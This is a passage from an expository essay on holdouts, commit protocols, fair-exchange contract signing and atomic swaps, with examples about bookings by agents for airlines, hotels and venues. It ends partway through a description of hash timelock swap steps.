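Suppose each plot is worth either 0 or 40 to its owner, with equal probability, and only the owner knows which. The project is still worth 100, so it should go ahead in seven of the eight equally likely cases, all except the one where all three plots are worth 40.

The developer makes one set of offers, which bind only if all three owners accept. Offering everyone 40 would cost 120, more than the project is worth. Offering everyone slightly more than 0 succeeds in one case in eight and earns the developer 12.5 on average. Its best choice is to offer 40 to one owner and almost nothing to the other two, which succeeds in two cases in eight and earns 15 on average. Nobody loses money because the deal is all-or-nothing, but in five of the eight cases a worthwhile project fails.

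A cleverer protocol could do better, but none could complete all seven worthwhile deals without outside money. An owner whose plot is worth 40 would sell in three-quarters of cases, and so needs at least 30 on average to avoid a loss. An owner whose plot is worth 0 could pretend it was worth 40, and so must also receive at least 30 on average to have a reason to tell the truth. The developer would therefore have to pay the three owners at least 90 on average. The project would go ahead in seven cases out of eight and be worth 100 each time, which averages only 87.5.

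The problem gets worse with more owners. With 300 owners and a project worth 10,000, the plots will be worth about 6,000 in total, so the project is almost certainly worth doing. But one owner's answer rarely affects whether it goes ahead, so an owner with a worthless plot can claim 40 at almost no risk. To get honest answers, the developer would have to pay nearly everyone close to 40, or about 12,000 in all. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if everyone must consent, values are private and nobody subsidises the deal, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead can fall towards zero as the number of parties grows, under any protocol.

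*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the two-party version, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, to AI agents. When a user's agent negotiates with a seller's agent and each has private information, some efficient trades will fail. The survey concludes that recovering these trades requires a centralised mechanism. But centralising the talks would not be enough alone, because the theorem also applies to an unsubsidised mediator between the same two parties.

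A program can still help parties keep their information private while they look for a deal. *A Smart-Contract to Resolve Multiple Equilibrium in Intermediated Trade* (2025) describes one for two broker-dealers and their two clients. Each dealer reports its client's trading terms and the smallest margin it will accept, and cryptography and special hardware keep the reports secret. If some equilibrium trade gives both dealers their minimum margins, the program selects one. This solves the problem of choosing among several acceptable trades, but it doesn't help when a trade would give one dealer less than its minimum.

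### Chains of two-party contracts

Greenlights need a program that covers every party, but in some deals no such program exists because the parties can only contract with their immediate partners. In *Contractual Chains*, Watson (2024) asks whether separate contracts between pairs can still produce an efficient result. In the main example, two technology firms want to collaborate. Each has a supplier whose work affects all four parties, but each supplier can contract only with its own firm.

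If both suppliers do the right work, the four parties get 16 in total. Suppose they use a simple protocol, with one round of offers and one of acceptances, and all contracts are private. A supplier could then get 9 by refusing its contract and acting selfishly while the other supplier, unaware of the refusal, still did its part. Since either supplier could do this, each will stay in the deal only if it expects at least 9. Each firm can secure 2 by signing nothing, so keeping all four parties in the deal would take at least 22, which is more than the 16 available.

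Watson proves that some deals fail for the same reason under any protocol that sets each pair a final date for changing its contract. The parties need to commit early and still be able to respond to what happens elsewhere. Watson's solution for *n* parties has *n* rounds for making arrangements, then *n* − 2 rounds for cancelling them, which is six rounds in total for the two firms and their suppliers.

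Two kinds of penalty keep parties from leaving the chain. Under an assurance penalty, a firm promises to pay its partner if its own supplier fails to do its part. Under a cancellation penalty, a party pays to leave an arrangement, and the amount rises over time. If a supplier pulls out, its firm expects to owe the assurance penalty, so it pays the smaller cancellation penalty and pulls out too. The cancellations spread until everyone is back at a worse outcome, including the party that started them, so nobody wants to cancel first.

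The theorem covers any group whose members are all connected, directly or through others, but its guarantee is weaker than Duffie and Wang's. The protocol has an efficient equilibrium but also inefficient ones, so the parties must somehow settle on the efficient one. Watson also assumes that everyone can verify every party's actions. If they can verify only some actions, then in some cases no protocol of this type achieves the efficient result. Watson does not let one contract depend on whether another exists, which the greenlight protocol requires.

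### Letting a majority bind the rest

Another remedy is to take away the veto. Governments that cannot repay their bonds have long faced holdouts. Bonds under New York law traditionally required every holder to consent to a cut in payments. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93 per cent of the debt had accepted new bonds worth much less. Some investment funds refused and sued. A New York court barred Argentina from paying the holders who had accepted unless it also paid those who had not, and Argentina defaulted again in 2014. It settled in 2016, and one fund, NML Capital, received about $2.3 billion for bonds with a face value of roughly $600 million.

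A collective action clause allows a large majority of bondholders, often 75 per cent by value, to change the payment terms for all of them. If holders vote separately on each bond, a fund can block the change to a €400 million bond by buying slightly more than €100 million of it, whereas blocking a pooled vote on €10 billion of bonds takes more than €2.5 billion. In 2012, Greece's parliament imposed a pooled vote on bonds under Greek law, and the result bound every holder. Holders of its foreign-law bonds voted on each bond separately and blocked the change in about half of them. Greece then paid the remaining holdouts, who had about €6 billion of bonds, in full. Model clauses published in 2014 therefore let issuers pool the vote across all their bonds, provided they offer every holder the same terms.

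A majority can also approve a bad deal. Suppose the plots are worth 10 each to Dora and Emil and 40 to Fay, and any two owners can accept an offer for all three. A developer with a project worth 50 offers 15 a plot. Dora and Emil accept and gain 5 each, the developer gains 5, and Fay loses 25. The project goes ahead even though it is worth 10 less than the land was to its owners. Bondholders are safer from this than suppliers with different costs, because bondholders have nearly identical claims. A vote also cannot make an unwilling supplier do good work.

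DeSantis and colleagues tested a way to override the veto at a price each owner chooses. Each owner declares a price, pays tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that much. An owner who declares too high a price pays more tax, and one who declares too low a price risks having to sell for less than the property is worth to them. In their experiment, one buyer faced four sellers whose plots were worth between 100,000 and 150,000 each in experimental money, and all values were private. Purchases were final, and a buyer who failed to get all four plots could resell the ones it had bought for only 100,000 each. The buyer had five rounds and lost 5 per cent of its earnings for each round in which somebody refused, according to a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, which published the study.

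Compared with an ordinary property tax, the declared-price tax raised the rate of successful assembly by more than half and the gains from trade by 124 per cent, even though more sellers asked for too much. A milder rule, which raised an owner's tax after the owner refused an offer, also raised the rate by more than half, but its 22.1 per cent rise in gains was not statistically significant. Each arrangement had only thirty negotiations.

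Competition can also weaken a veto. Isaac, Kitchens and Portillo (2016) let prospective sellers compete to provide the site, without conditional contracts, and this more than doubled the rate of successful assembly. An agent that needs a translation service and a payment service can usually find several of each, so it faces a serious holdout only where a supplier has no substitute.

### Pledges that bind at a threshold

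An assurance contract collects pledges that take effect only if enough parties make them. Suppose a shared project costs 100 and would be worth 30 to each of ten firms. The organiser asks each firm to pledge 20 and goes ahead if it gets at least five pledges. If it gets fewer, it returns the money. No firm risks paying for a project that doesn't go ahead, and no single firm can veto the project, because the organiser can do without any five of the ten.

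Refunds leave two problems. First, a firm that expects five others to pledge would rather keep its 20 and benefit from the project without paying. Second, if every firm expects the others to stay out, none has a reason to pledge, so the project can fail although everyone wants it. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy for the second problem. If the total falls short, the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who pledged. A firm that expects failure then has a reason to pledge, so everyone staying out is no longer stable. The organiser must have the money for the bonus and be confident enough of success to risk it.

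If the project needs all ten firms, each has a veto again. The fixed pledge prevents a firm from naming a higher price, but only if the organiser will not make a better offer after the first attempt fails. A developer who needs three particular plots faces the same problem.

The same principle works for things other than money. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) describes a public letter whose signatures stay secret until, say, 200 professors have signed, so that nobody has to take a controversial position alone. The benefit can be modest. In Cashman's example, people sign once an index of favourable conditions reaches 0.618, while they would speak openly at 0.643. The threshold must be within reach, and the signers have to trust whoever holds the list, since a dishonest organiser could collect the names to leak them.

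## Two-phase commit among self-interested parties

Greenlights and conditional payments work only if several contracts can take effect together. Database engineers faced the same problem when one operation had to change records on several machines, any of which might crash halfway through. Their standard solution is two-phase commit. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where parties who distrust each other appoint an escrow officer, and compares the protocol to a wedding, where the minister pronounces the couple married only after each has said "I do".

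### How two-phase commit works

Suppose one travel company keeps its flights, hotel rooms and venues in three databases on separate machines, and a customer wants to book one of each. A program called the coordinator runs the vote, and the three databases are the participants. Each machine keeps a log on storage that survives a crash. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *Distributed Recovery*, describe the steps:

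1. *Prepare.* The coordinator logs that a vote has started and asks every participant whether it can go ahead.
2. *Vote.* A participant that can do its part keeps the seats or rooms locked, logs "yes", and then sends its yes. A participant that can't do its part sends a no and drops out at once.
3. *Decision.* If every vote is yes, the coordinator logs "commit" and then tells everyone to commit. If any vote is no, or fails to arrive in time, it logs "abort" and informs everyone who voted yes.
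4. *Acknowledgement.* Each participant logs the decision, carries it out, releases its locks and confirms. The coordinator keeps its own record until everyone has confirmed, because a participant that crashed may still need to ask what happened.

The coordinator must log its decision before sending it. If it sent "commit" first and crashed before logging the decision, it would restart, find no decision in its log, and abort a booking that the hotel database had already completed.

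A participant can abort on its own at any time before it votes yes. Voting yes begins what Bernstein and colleagues call its uncertainty period. It can't abort alone during this period, because the others may also have voted yes and the coordinator may already have told one of them to commit, and it can't commit alone, because another participant may have voted no. It has to keep holding its locks until it learns the decision.

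If the coordinator crashes at this point, the participants can ask one another for the decision. A participant that has heard it can pass it on, and one that hasn't voted can abort for everybody. But if they have all voted yes and none has heard the decision, they are stuck until the coordinator recovers. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) describes a case in which the coordinator and one participant crash together. The remaining participant can't tell whether the crashed participant had already committed, so it has to wait as well.

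Participants could avoid the uncertainty period only if each cast its vote and learned everyone else's at the same instant. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that every commit protocol may leave a participant blocked if messages can fail to arrive.

### When the participants are rivals

Bernstein and colleagues assume that a machine either works correctly or stops. Two-phase commit is a protocol for cooperating machines, so applying it to rival firms is only an illustration, but it shows when one party gains power over the rest.

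Suppose an airline, a hotel and a venue each have an agent, and a booking service acts as coordinator. They have settled the prices, and each supplier expects a profit of 200. Once a supplier votes yes, it can't sell the same stock to anyone else. This costs the airline 60 an hour in missed sales, the hotel 30 and the venue 10.

The airline and the hotel vote yes at noon, and the venue has until midnight. The venue's agent offers to vote at once for a fee and will otherwise wait until the last minute. Waiting would cost the other two 90 an hour, or 1,080 in all, so they would pay a fee of at most 1,080. If they split the saving equally with the venue, the fee would be 540. If the venue waits, the delay will have used up the airline's profit of 200 by 3:20 p.m., but the airline can no longer withdraw.

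The venue loses almost nothing by carrying out this threat. It doesn't lock its own hall until it votes, so it can look for a better customer in the meantime, and it still earns its 200 if it votes yes before midnight. It could also threaten to vote no, but that is an ordinary veto, which doesn't depend on locks and would lose the venue its profit.

A deadline for votes limits the fee. If the coordinator aborts when a vote is still missing after one hour, the venue can charge at most 90 for voting early. With a five-minute deadline, it can charge at most 7.50. But very short deadlines would also end deals in which an agent needs a manager's approval. The coordinator can also ask for votes one at a time, starting with the supplier whose stock is cheapest to hold. If the venue and the hotel vote first, the airline can charge at most 40 for each hour it might delay.

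Suppose all three have voted yes and the coordinator refuses to announce its decision until they pay. Together the suppliers lose 100 an hour, and two-phase commit gives them no deadline after which they may leave. A day's delay costs them 2,400 and a week's costs 16,800, although they expected to earn only 600 from the booking. In practice they would sell their stock long before then, risking that the coordinator had already committed.

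A deadline for the decision would also cap this demand, but it could leave the booking half made. If each supplier could release its stock after an hour, the coordinator could demand at most 100. In the last minute, it could also tell the airline to commit and tell the hotel nothing, leaving the customer with a flight and no room. The same thing would happen if an honest coordinator's message arrived late. A deadline for votes is safer, because nobody can commit while a vote is missing.

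### Replacing a coordinator that disappears

Skeen's three-phase commit avoids blocking when machines may crash but the network always works. It adds a round of messages to two-phase commit. The coordinator tells everyone that all the votes were yes, waits for them to acknowledge it, and only then tells them to commit.

If the coordinator disappears, one of the participants takes over. If the new coordinator has not heard that all the votes were yes, nobody can have committed yet, so it can safely abort. If it has heard, it can safely commit. But if the network splits, the airline may have heard the result while the hotel, on the other side of the split, has not. Each side then appoints its own coordinator, and one commits while the other aborts.

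Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, point out that a classic account of non-blocking commit does not explain what to do when two machines both claim to be in charge. In their protocol, Paxos Commit, 2*F* + 1 coordinators can continue after any *F* of them fail. A majority of them must record each participant's vote, so with three coordinators the vote survives the loss of one. If the coordinators share machines with the participants, protecting a five-participant transaction against one failure raises the number of messages from 12 to 17.

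In the booking, three independent firms could each run a coordinator, so that none could profit by going silent alone. But Paxos Commit relies on every working machine to follow the rules, so it does not protect against a coordinator that lies.

The venue can still sell its vote. If it stays silent long enough, the coordinators can record an abort on its behalf, but they can't record a yes it never sent. Three-phase commit has the same limit. The limit keeps the others from binding the venue to a contract it hasn't accepted, but it also gives the venue its power to delay.

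### Committing one step at a time

Locks cause problems even among cooperating machines, because a long operation delays every short one that needs the same records. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long operation into steps, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. If a later step fails, the system runs a compensating transaction for each completed step, such as cancelling a booked flight.

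Gray had already illustrated the difficulty with a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels. The airline treats its reservation as complete, so the travel agent can't abort it and has to cancel it with a compensating transaction instead. If all else fails, Gray suggests, that transaction might just send a person a message asking for help.

In *ACTA*, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) define a saga so that its steps can commit before the saga as a whole does. A saga is therefore not atomic, and others may act on a booking before the customer cancels it. Some steps also have no remedy. For example, once a cash machine has paid out, the bank can't undo the withdrawal by correcting its records.

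With a saga, the airline and the hotel no longer have to keep stock locked while they wait, but the customer takes on a new risk. Suppose the customer has booked the flight and the hotel, with cancellation fees of 150 and 100, and is now negotiating with the venue. If these talks fail, the customer loses 250, so an equal split of the gains raises the venue's price by 125. This is another case of hold-up after a sunk investment. Free cancellation would protect the customer, but the suppliers would then risk turning away other buyers for a customer who might never come.

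The best booking order depends on what the customer fears most. A venue with no substitute should come first, while the customer has no cancellation fees to lose, but one that gives no refunds should wait until everything else is certain. If the venue has both features, no order removes the risk.

Compensation is also less reliable between firms than inside one database. A company's own system can run the cancellation, but a customer needs the airline to accept the cancellation and return money it already holds. The airline's agent can use that request to bargain again.

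### Deals among parties who may cheat

Herlihy and colleagues gave up on all-or-nothing deals because they assume that any number of parties may break the rules, and nobody can force those parties to finish the protocol. In one of their examples, a broker, Alice, exchanges Bob's coins of one currency for Carol's coins of another, using her own reserves of both to save time. A virus then makes Alice stop communicating with Bob. Bob's part of the exchange fails and he takes his coins back, while Carol's part goes through as agreed. The deal is only partly completed, and only Alice loses.

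They replace all-or-nothing with three guarantees:

- Every party that follows the protocol ends up with an acceptable result. Completing the whole deal and exchanging nothing both count as acceptable, and so does anything better than either. A party may also choose to accept a partial deal.
- No asset belonging to such a party stays in escrow forever.
- If everyone follows the protocol and is willing to accept the result, all the transfers happen.

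The guarantee of an acceptable result covers who owns what at the end, but not how long the parties wait. If the airline gets its seats back after twelve hours, the result counts as acceptable even though the airline has lost 720 in sales. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that each party could put up a small deposit and lose it if they are the first to make the deal fail.

In the ticket-broker example, Alice buys tickets from Bob and resells them to Carol. Bob puts the tickets into escrow on one ledger, and Carol puts her 101 coins into escrow on the other. The parties then provisionally transfer the tickets from Bob to Alice to Carol, and the coins from Carol to Alice, who keeps one and passes 100 to Bob. Alice needs no money of her own. Before voting, everyone checks what they are about to receive. For example, only Carol can decide whether these are the seats she wants.

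In the *timelock protocol*, the parties vote on each ledger separately, and an escrow contract releases its asset once it has all three votes. Bob wants the coins, so he posts his vote on the coin ledger. Carol copies it to the ticket ledger because she wants the tickets.

The deadlines must leave time to copy votes between ledgers. Suppose a party may need up to an hour to notice a vote on one ledger and copy it to the other. If Alice votes on the coin ledger at the last moment, Carol's coins go to Bob before Carol can copy the vote and claim the tickets. A later deadline on the ticket ledger would reverse the problem, because Alice could then vote there at the last moment and leave Bob no time to claim the coins. The protocol therefore allows an extra hour each time somebody copies a vote. Alice's own vote must arrive within one hour, a copy from Bob within two, and a copy that Carol makes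 of Bob's copy within three. After three hours, a contract that still lacks a vote refunds its asset.

The interval must also be long enough to outlast an attack on the network. If attackers kept Alice and Carol offline after Bob had collected the coins, he could get the tickets back as well. A longer interval makes this attack more expensive, but it also lets a party that never votes freeze the others' assets for longer. With an interval of four hours and four parties (the customer and the three suppliers), the booking could stay frozen for 16 hours after voting began, which would cost the airline alone 960.

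The alternative is the *certified blockchain protocol*, in which everyone votes on one shared ledger that records the votes in order. The deal commits if all the parties vote to commit before anyone votes to abort. Any party can then take proof of the outcome to the ticket and coin contracts. Until the last vote arrives, a party that has voted to commit can still vote to abort, though it should first give the others reasonable time to vote. Carol is therefore never trapped as the airline was, and a slow voter can demand payment only while the others are willing to wait.

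In return, everyone has to trust the validators who run the shared ledger, because they could make a deal fail by ignoring its votes. Herlihy and colleagues sketch a proof that every protocol needs a shared ledger if messages can take unpredictably long. A ledger like Bitcoin's is a poor choice because later blocks can overturn earlier ones. A party could publicly vote to commit while secretly preparing a block that contained its vote to abort. It could then use the abort record to keep its own assets and the commit record to collect what the others owed it.

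The table compares the two protocols. Its last two rows give the maximum number of signatures each escrow contract might have to check, for a shared ledger with 100 validators of whom up to 33 may be dishonest.

| | Timelock protocol | Shared-ledger protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What ends a stalled deal | A preset deadline | A vote to abort |
| Effect of a long network attack | A party can lose its assets | Assets stay frozen until the attack ends |
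| Can the deal succeed for one honest party and fail for another? | Yes | No |
| Signatures to check with 3 parties | 9 | 34 |
| Signatures to check with 10 parties | 100 | 34 |

### Transactions for language-model agents

Several recent systems apply these database methods to agents built on language models. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email that can't be unsent. The agent uses its tools as usual, but the software that runs it decides when the effects become permanent. *Cordon* (2026) is closer to two-phase commit because it holds back external effects until it has checked the whole task, then either releases them or aborts. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a similar unit of work that commits only if it meets set conditions, and *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to planning by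 several agents.

These systems mainly address errors and offer little protection against strategic behaviour. *SagaLLM*, for example, addresses inconsistent states, partial failures and unreliable execution. In *Atomix* and *Cordon*, one piece of software decides when effects become final, which is reasonable if a single firm runs everything. But an airline has no reason to let a customer's software decide when its seats count as sold. None of these systems gives a rival's agent a reason to vote promptly.

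Suppliers' tools may not support this kind of transaction. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight recurring faults, including duplicated actions and actions that persist after the agent aborts them. It also identifies four points where a tool call can't give a general guarantee if the agent can't see how the tool works. Trofimov and Novikov examined the standard labels on 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and concluded that tools need reusable transactional contracts.

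*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) allows for dishonest agents. If up to *f* agents may behave arbitrarily, the group can commit to a shared verdict only when at least 2*f* + 1 agents support it, and it aborts if it can't reach a valid agreement. This suits a panel of agents that must answer a question, but it doesn't solve the booking problem, because the customer, the airline and the hotel can't provide a venue by agreeing among themselves.

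*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) combines compensation with bonds. A bond could in principle cover the airline's lost sales, but only after someone established who caused the delay, and the airline can't distinguish an agent that withholds its vote from one whose message got lost.

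## Signing a contract when one side must sign first

Commit protocols and greenlights rely on messages that bind their senders. Such a message usually carries a digital signature, which only the signer can produce and anyone can check. Suppose Alice is selling Bob a machine for 100, and they have agreed on the text of the contract. If Alice sends her signature first, Bob can keep it and send nothing back, and Alice can do the same if Bob goes first. Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem. People signing on paper avoid it by meeting at one table, but a network has no equivalent.

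Making the contract binding only once both have signed doesn't help, because Bob could hold Alice's signature and add his own whenever it suited him. Meanwhile, Alice wouldn't know whether she still had a machine to sell. An expiry date would shorten her wait, but Bob could sign in the last minute, and she would depend on him to tell her that he had.

### Why two parties can't manage it alone

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no deterministic protocol between two parties can be fair, as Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues recount in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*. Neither party can produce the other's signature at the start, and both can at the end. Each message adds only to what its recipient knows, so some message must be the first to give its recipient a complete contract, while the sender still lacks one. The recipient can cheat by quitting at that point, and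 adding more messages only changes when that point comes.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange is impossible unless there is some process that everyone trusts in advance. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner had argued for the same requirement in 1999 by relating fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting machines to agree on one value even if some fail. But Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, found that when machines can only crash, some conditions allow fair exchange but not consensus, and others do the reverse.

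An older idea was to make the unfairness small. Alice and Bob could each encrypt their signature with a long key, then take turns revealing their keys one bit at a time. If Bob quits when he has 39 bits of Alice's key left to guess, she has 40 left of his, so she must try about twice as many keys. That is tolerable if their computers are equally fast, but not if his is a thousand times faster. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie also point out in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* that when the messages stop, Alice can't tell whether Bob has given up or is still working towards a contract.

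The details are also easy to get wrong. PRISM's *Contract signing*, a case study for software that checks protocols, describes a scheme in which A always reveals each bit before B does. B needs one complete pair of A's secrets, so he can quit as soon as he has it, leaving A without a complete pair of his.

Random choices can reduce the advantage of quitting, but there is a limit to how much. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin over the network. Alice sends the hash of a secret bit, Bob sends a bit openly, and Alice reveals hers. The result is heads if the bits match. Alice learns the result first, so if she wants heads and sees tails, she can go silent. Bob then has to toss a coin of his own, and Alice gets heads three-quarters of the time. (If silence counted as a loss for Alice, Bob could win by pretending that her message never came.)

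Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* showed in 1986 that no protocol can fully prevent this. With *r* rounds, a party can always shift the result by an amount on the order of 1/*r*. Each party needs a fallback result in case the other quits. At the start the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree half the time, and at the end they must always agree. The chance of agreement must therefore rise by at least 1/(2*r*) in some round. During that round, one party knows more about the result than the other's fallback reflects, and it gains by quitting when the result looks unfavourable. Moran, Naor and Segev's *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* later gave a protocol that matches this limit, so keeping the bias near one per cent takes on the order of a hundred rounds.

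Cleve's bound applies to contracts because a perfectly fair exchange would also give a perfectly fair coin. Alice and Bob could each send the hash of a secret bit and then exchange the bits fairly, so neither would see the result first. Protocols that Cleve cites toss fair coins if fewer than half the parties are faulty, but one cheat in a two-party deal is half the parties. In *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Beimel, Omri and Orlov state the same bound for larger groups in which at least half the parties may cheat.

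### An arbiter who acts only in disputes

The obvious remedy is for a trusted third party to collect both signatures before passing either on. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe this arrangement for two strangers who want to show each other their identity cards at the same moment. But an arbiter that handles every exchange can become a bottleneck, charge fees and learn what everyone is exchanging.

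In 1998, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, proposed calling the arbiter only when something goes wrong. Protocols of this kind are called optimistic. Earlier ones had relied on time limits, which left one party waiting if they were long and exposed the other to cheating if they were short. In the new design, either party could end the exchange at any time by contacting the arbiter. Shmatikov and Mitchell, in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, set out the version for contracts:

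1. Alice picks a secret random number and sends Bob a signed message containing the contract text and the hash of her number.
2. Bob replies with a signed message that contains hers and the hash of his own secret number.
3. Alice reveals her number.
4. Bob reveals his.

The two signed messages and the two numbers together make up the contract. If Bob doesn't answer the first message, Alice can send the arbiter an *abort* request. Either party can send a *resolve* request once it has both signed messages, and the arbiter then countersigns them to make an equally valid replacement contract. The arbiter acts on whichever request arrives first and gives the same answer to every later one.

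Bob can't request an abort. Before he replies, he doesn't need one because he can ignore Alice's message, and after he replies, he can no longer withdraw. Alice can request an abort, but she may not get one. Bob could write his reply, send it to the arbiter instead of to her, and get a replacement contract. If Alice then asked to abort, she would receive that contract instead. So once she sends her first message, she has to accept that the deal may go through.

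Shmatikov and Mitchell checked the design with a program that searches every reachable state of a small model. They found that a dishonest party could obtain a valid contract while the honest party could get only a replacement contract that didn't match it. A small change to one message fixed this.

### Taking a half-signed contract to a rival

Researchers judge these protocols by four properties:

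- *Fairness*: if one party gets the other's signature, the other can get theirs too, with the arbiter's help if necessary.
- *Timeliness*: each party can end the exchange at any point without the other's cooperation, and then either has the contract or knows that the other can never get it.
- *Balance*: neither party ever has the power both to complete the contract and to cancel it.
- *Abuse-freeness*: neither party can prove to an outsider that it has this power.

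The protocol above is fair and timely if the arbiter is honest and every request eventually arrives, but it isn't balanced if Bob is patient. After step 2, Alice has both signed messages. As long as Bob waits to hear from her, she can either complete the contract by going on to step 3 or cancel it by falsely telling the arbiter that Bob never replied.

Alice can also prove it, because anyone can check Bob's signed reply. Suppose the machine is worth nothing to her and 130 to a rival buyer, Carol. If Carol thinks Alice has no other buyer, an equal split sets the price at 65. But Alice can show her Bob's signature on a contract for 100. Alice's outside option is now 100, so she and Carol split only the remaining 30, and the price rises to 115. Alice then aborts the contract with Bob, who loses the machine, and sells to Carol for 50 more than she would have received without his signature.

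Garay and colleagues, who introduced the term "abuse-free", designed a signature that would convince Alice but not Carol. In effect, Bob's reply proves that "either Bob signed this or Alice did". Alice knows she didn't sign it, so Bob must have. Carol can't rule out that Alice forged the reply. Either Bob or the arbiter can later convert the reply into an ordinary signature, which keeps the exchange fair.

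The method fails if Alice and Carol arranged from the start to split Alice's secret key so that neither could use it alone. Carol would then know that Alice hadn't forged Bob's reply. To prevent this, Garay and colleagues would make people prove that they know their own key before anyone certifies it. Even then, the design only takes away Alice's proof. She can still choose between completing and cancelling the contract, and Carol may believe her without proof.

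### Why waiting gives the other side control

Chadha and colleagues proved that no two-party protocol can remove this power if it is fair, timely and optimistic and has an honest arbiter. They assumed that one signer follows the rules but is patient, meaning that this signer waits for the other side's message even when the rules allow a call to the arbiter. The other signer may cheat in any way. At some point after the start, the cheating signer will be able to choose whether to complete the contract or cancel it.

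The proof follows a run that finishes without the arbiter, with Bob as the patient signer. The first step that gives Alice any chance of getting his signature must be one that Bob takes, here his reply. Just before it, Alice had no way to get a contract, so timeliness must have let her end the exchange knowing that Bob would never get one either. She keeps that power after Bob's reply, because it goes to her and not to the arbiter. She can also complete the contract by continuing, since Bob will do his part.

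Going second does not protect a party. If Alice is the one who goes second, her opening message puts her in the same position, because Bob can ignore or accept it while she waits to find out which.

Chadha and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage of signing first with a stockbroker. In their example, a buyer signs a contract to pay 100 for a share the broker doesn't yet own. If the broker finds one for 97 while the buyer waits, she completes the sale and keeps 3. If the price rises to 104, she tells the arbiter that the buyer never replied. Meanwhile, the buyer can't use the money for anything else. The broker has a free option, which is also the main danger when parties swap assets instead of signatures.

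The model does not measure time, so the theorem proves that the moment of control exists but not how long it lasts or what it is worth. The model also assumes that cryptography is unbreakable, and it may not cover protocols that depend essentially on chance. Bob could avoid the problem by taking Alice's first message straight to the arbiter, but if everyone did that, the arbiter would handle every contract. Software can limit its wait to seconds where a person might wait for days, which leaves a broker little time to look for a better price.

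### More than two signers

A customer who books a flight, a hotel and a venue needs a contract that binds all four parties or none. With more than two signers, several can cheat together, and the arbiter finds it harder to tell who is honest.

Suppose Alice is honest and Bob and Carol are not. Bob asks the arbiter for help at the start, receives an abort, and continues the protocol anyway. Carol then does the same. The messages she shows the arbiter don't yet reveal that Bob continued, so the arbiter confirms the abort. Alice now sends her signature, gets nothing back, and turns to the arbiter. Her messages prove that Bob lied, but not that Carol did. The arbiter has promised Carol that the contract is aborted and can't break that promise to someone who may be honest, so Bob and Carol keep Alice's signature and she is left without a contract.

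This is called abort chaining. To prevent it, Alice must wait to sign until she has enough promises to expose every possible chain of liars. Each extra signer can make the chain one link longer, so the protocol needs more rounds of promises. *Generalizing Multi-party Contract Signing* (Mauw and Radomirović, 2015) proved that *n* signers need at least *n* + 1 steps that must happen one after another.

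Protocols that use the fewest steps send many messages. If every signer writes to every other signer at each step, four signers need 5 steps and 60 messages, and ten need 11 steps and 990 messages. Mauw and Radomirović also designed a protocol in which subcontractors communicate only with a main contractor. It takes 10 steps and 30 messages for four signers, or 22 steps and 198 messages for ten. This would suit the booking, because the airline and the hotel would not have to deal with each other.

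Experts have repeatedly made mistakes in designing multi-party signing protocols. Mauw and Radomirović recount that a protocol by Garay and MacKenzie was unfair, and that other researchers then found abort chaining in the repaired version with more than five signers. Mauw and Radomirović also show that adding a single step to a fair protocol can make it unfair. Agents that improvise a signing procedure for each new group are therefore likely to get it wrong.

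### Signing without a standing arbiter

Parties with no arbiter can't be guaranteed fairness. One alternative to a single arbiter is to spread the trust over a group. *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) finds that several arbiters who don't communicate can't replace a single trusted one, so the members of the group have to coordinate, as the validators of a shared ledger do. Enough of them must also be honest.

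Another approach relies on the parties' own interests. *On Defendability of Security Properties* (Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, 2014) cites a result by Adam Groce and Jonathan Katz that gradual release can work without an arbiter if both sides strictly gain from a fair exchange and behave rationally. This fits a routine sale better than a deal in which the other side's signature is worth more to a cheat than everything they would lose by cheating.

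Alice and Bob could also divide the sale into ten contracts of 10, if the goods allow it, so that neither risks more than 10 at a time. But like reputation, this protection can fail if both know which contract is the last.

Jamroga and colleagues asked who could keep the four-step protocol fair if the arbiter might fail. Once Alice has given her signature, only Bob can, by sending his immediately. Without a reliable arbiter, the party with the most to lose from being caught cheating should therefore sign last. If Bob is a well-known firm and Alice is a stranger, Alice should sign first.

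## Atomic swaps and the free option

When Alice and Bob exchange digital tokens instead of signatures, they don't need an arbiter, because the ledgers that record the tokens can enforce deadlines. But neither ledger can read the other, so one party still has to commit first. The standard method is the atomic swap, which Tier Nolan described on a Bitcoin forum in 2013. A party who follows its steps on time can't lose their tokens to the other side. However, the swap also lets one party watch the market for a day before deciding whether to trade.

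### A swap step by step

Suppose Alice has 10,000 digital dollars on one ledger and wants Bob's tokens, which are on another ledger and are also worth $10,000. Each of them uses a hash timelock contract (HTLC). It pays the other party if they supply a secret that matches a published hash before a deadline, and otherwise refunds the depositor. Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, describe the steps and the usual deadlines:

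1. Alice picks a random secret and computes its hash. She locks her dollars in a contract that pays Bob if he supplies the secret within 48 hours.
2. Bob copies the hash from her contract. He locks his tokens in a contract that pays Alice if she supplies the secret within 24 hours.
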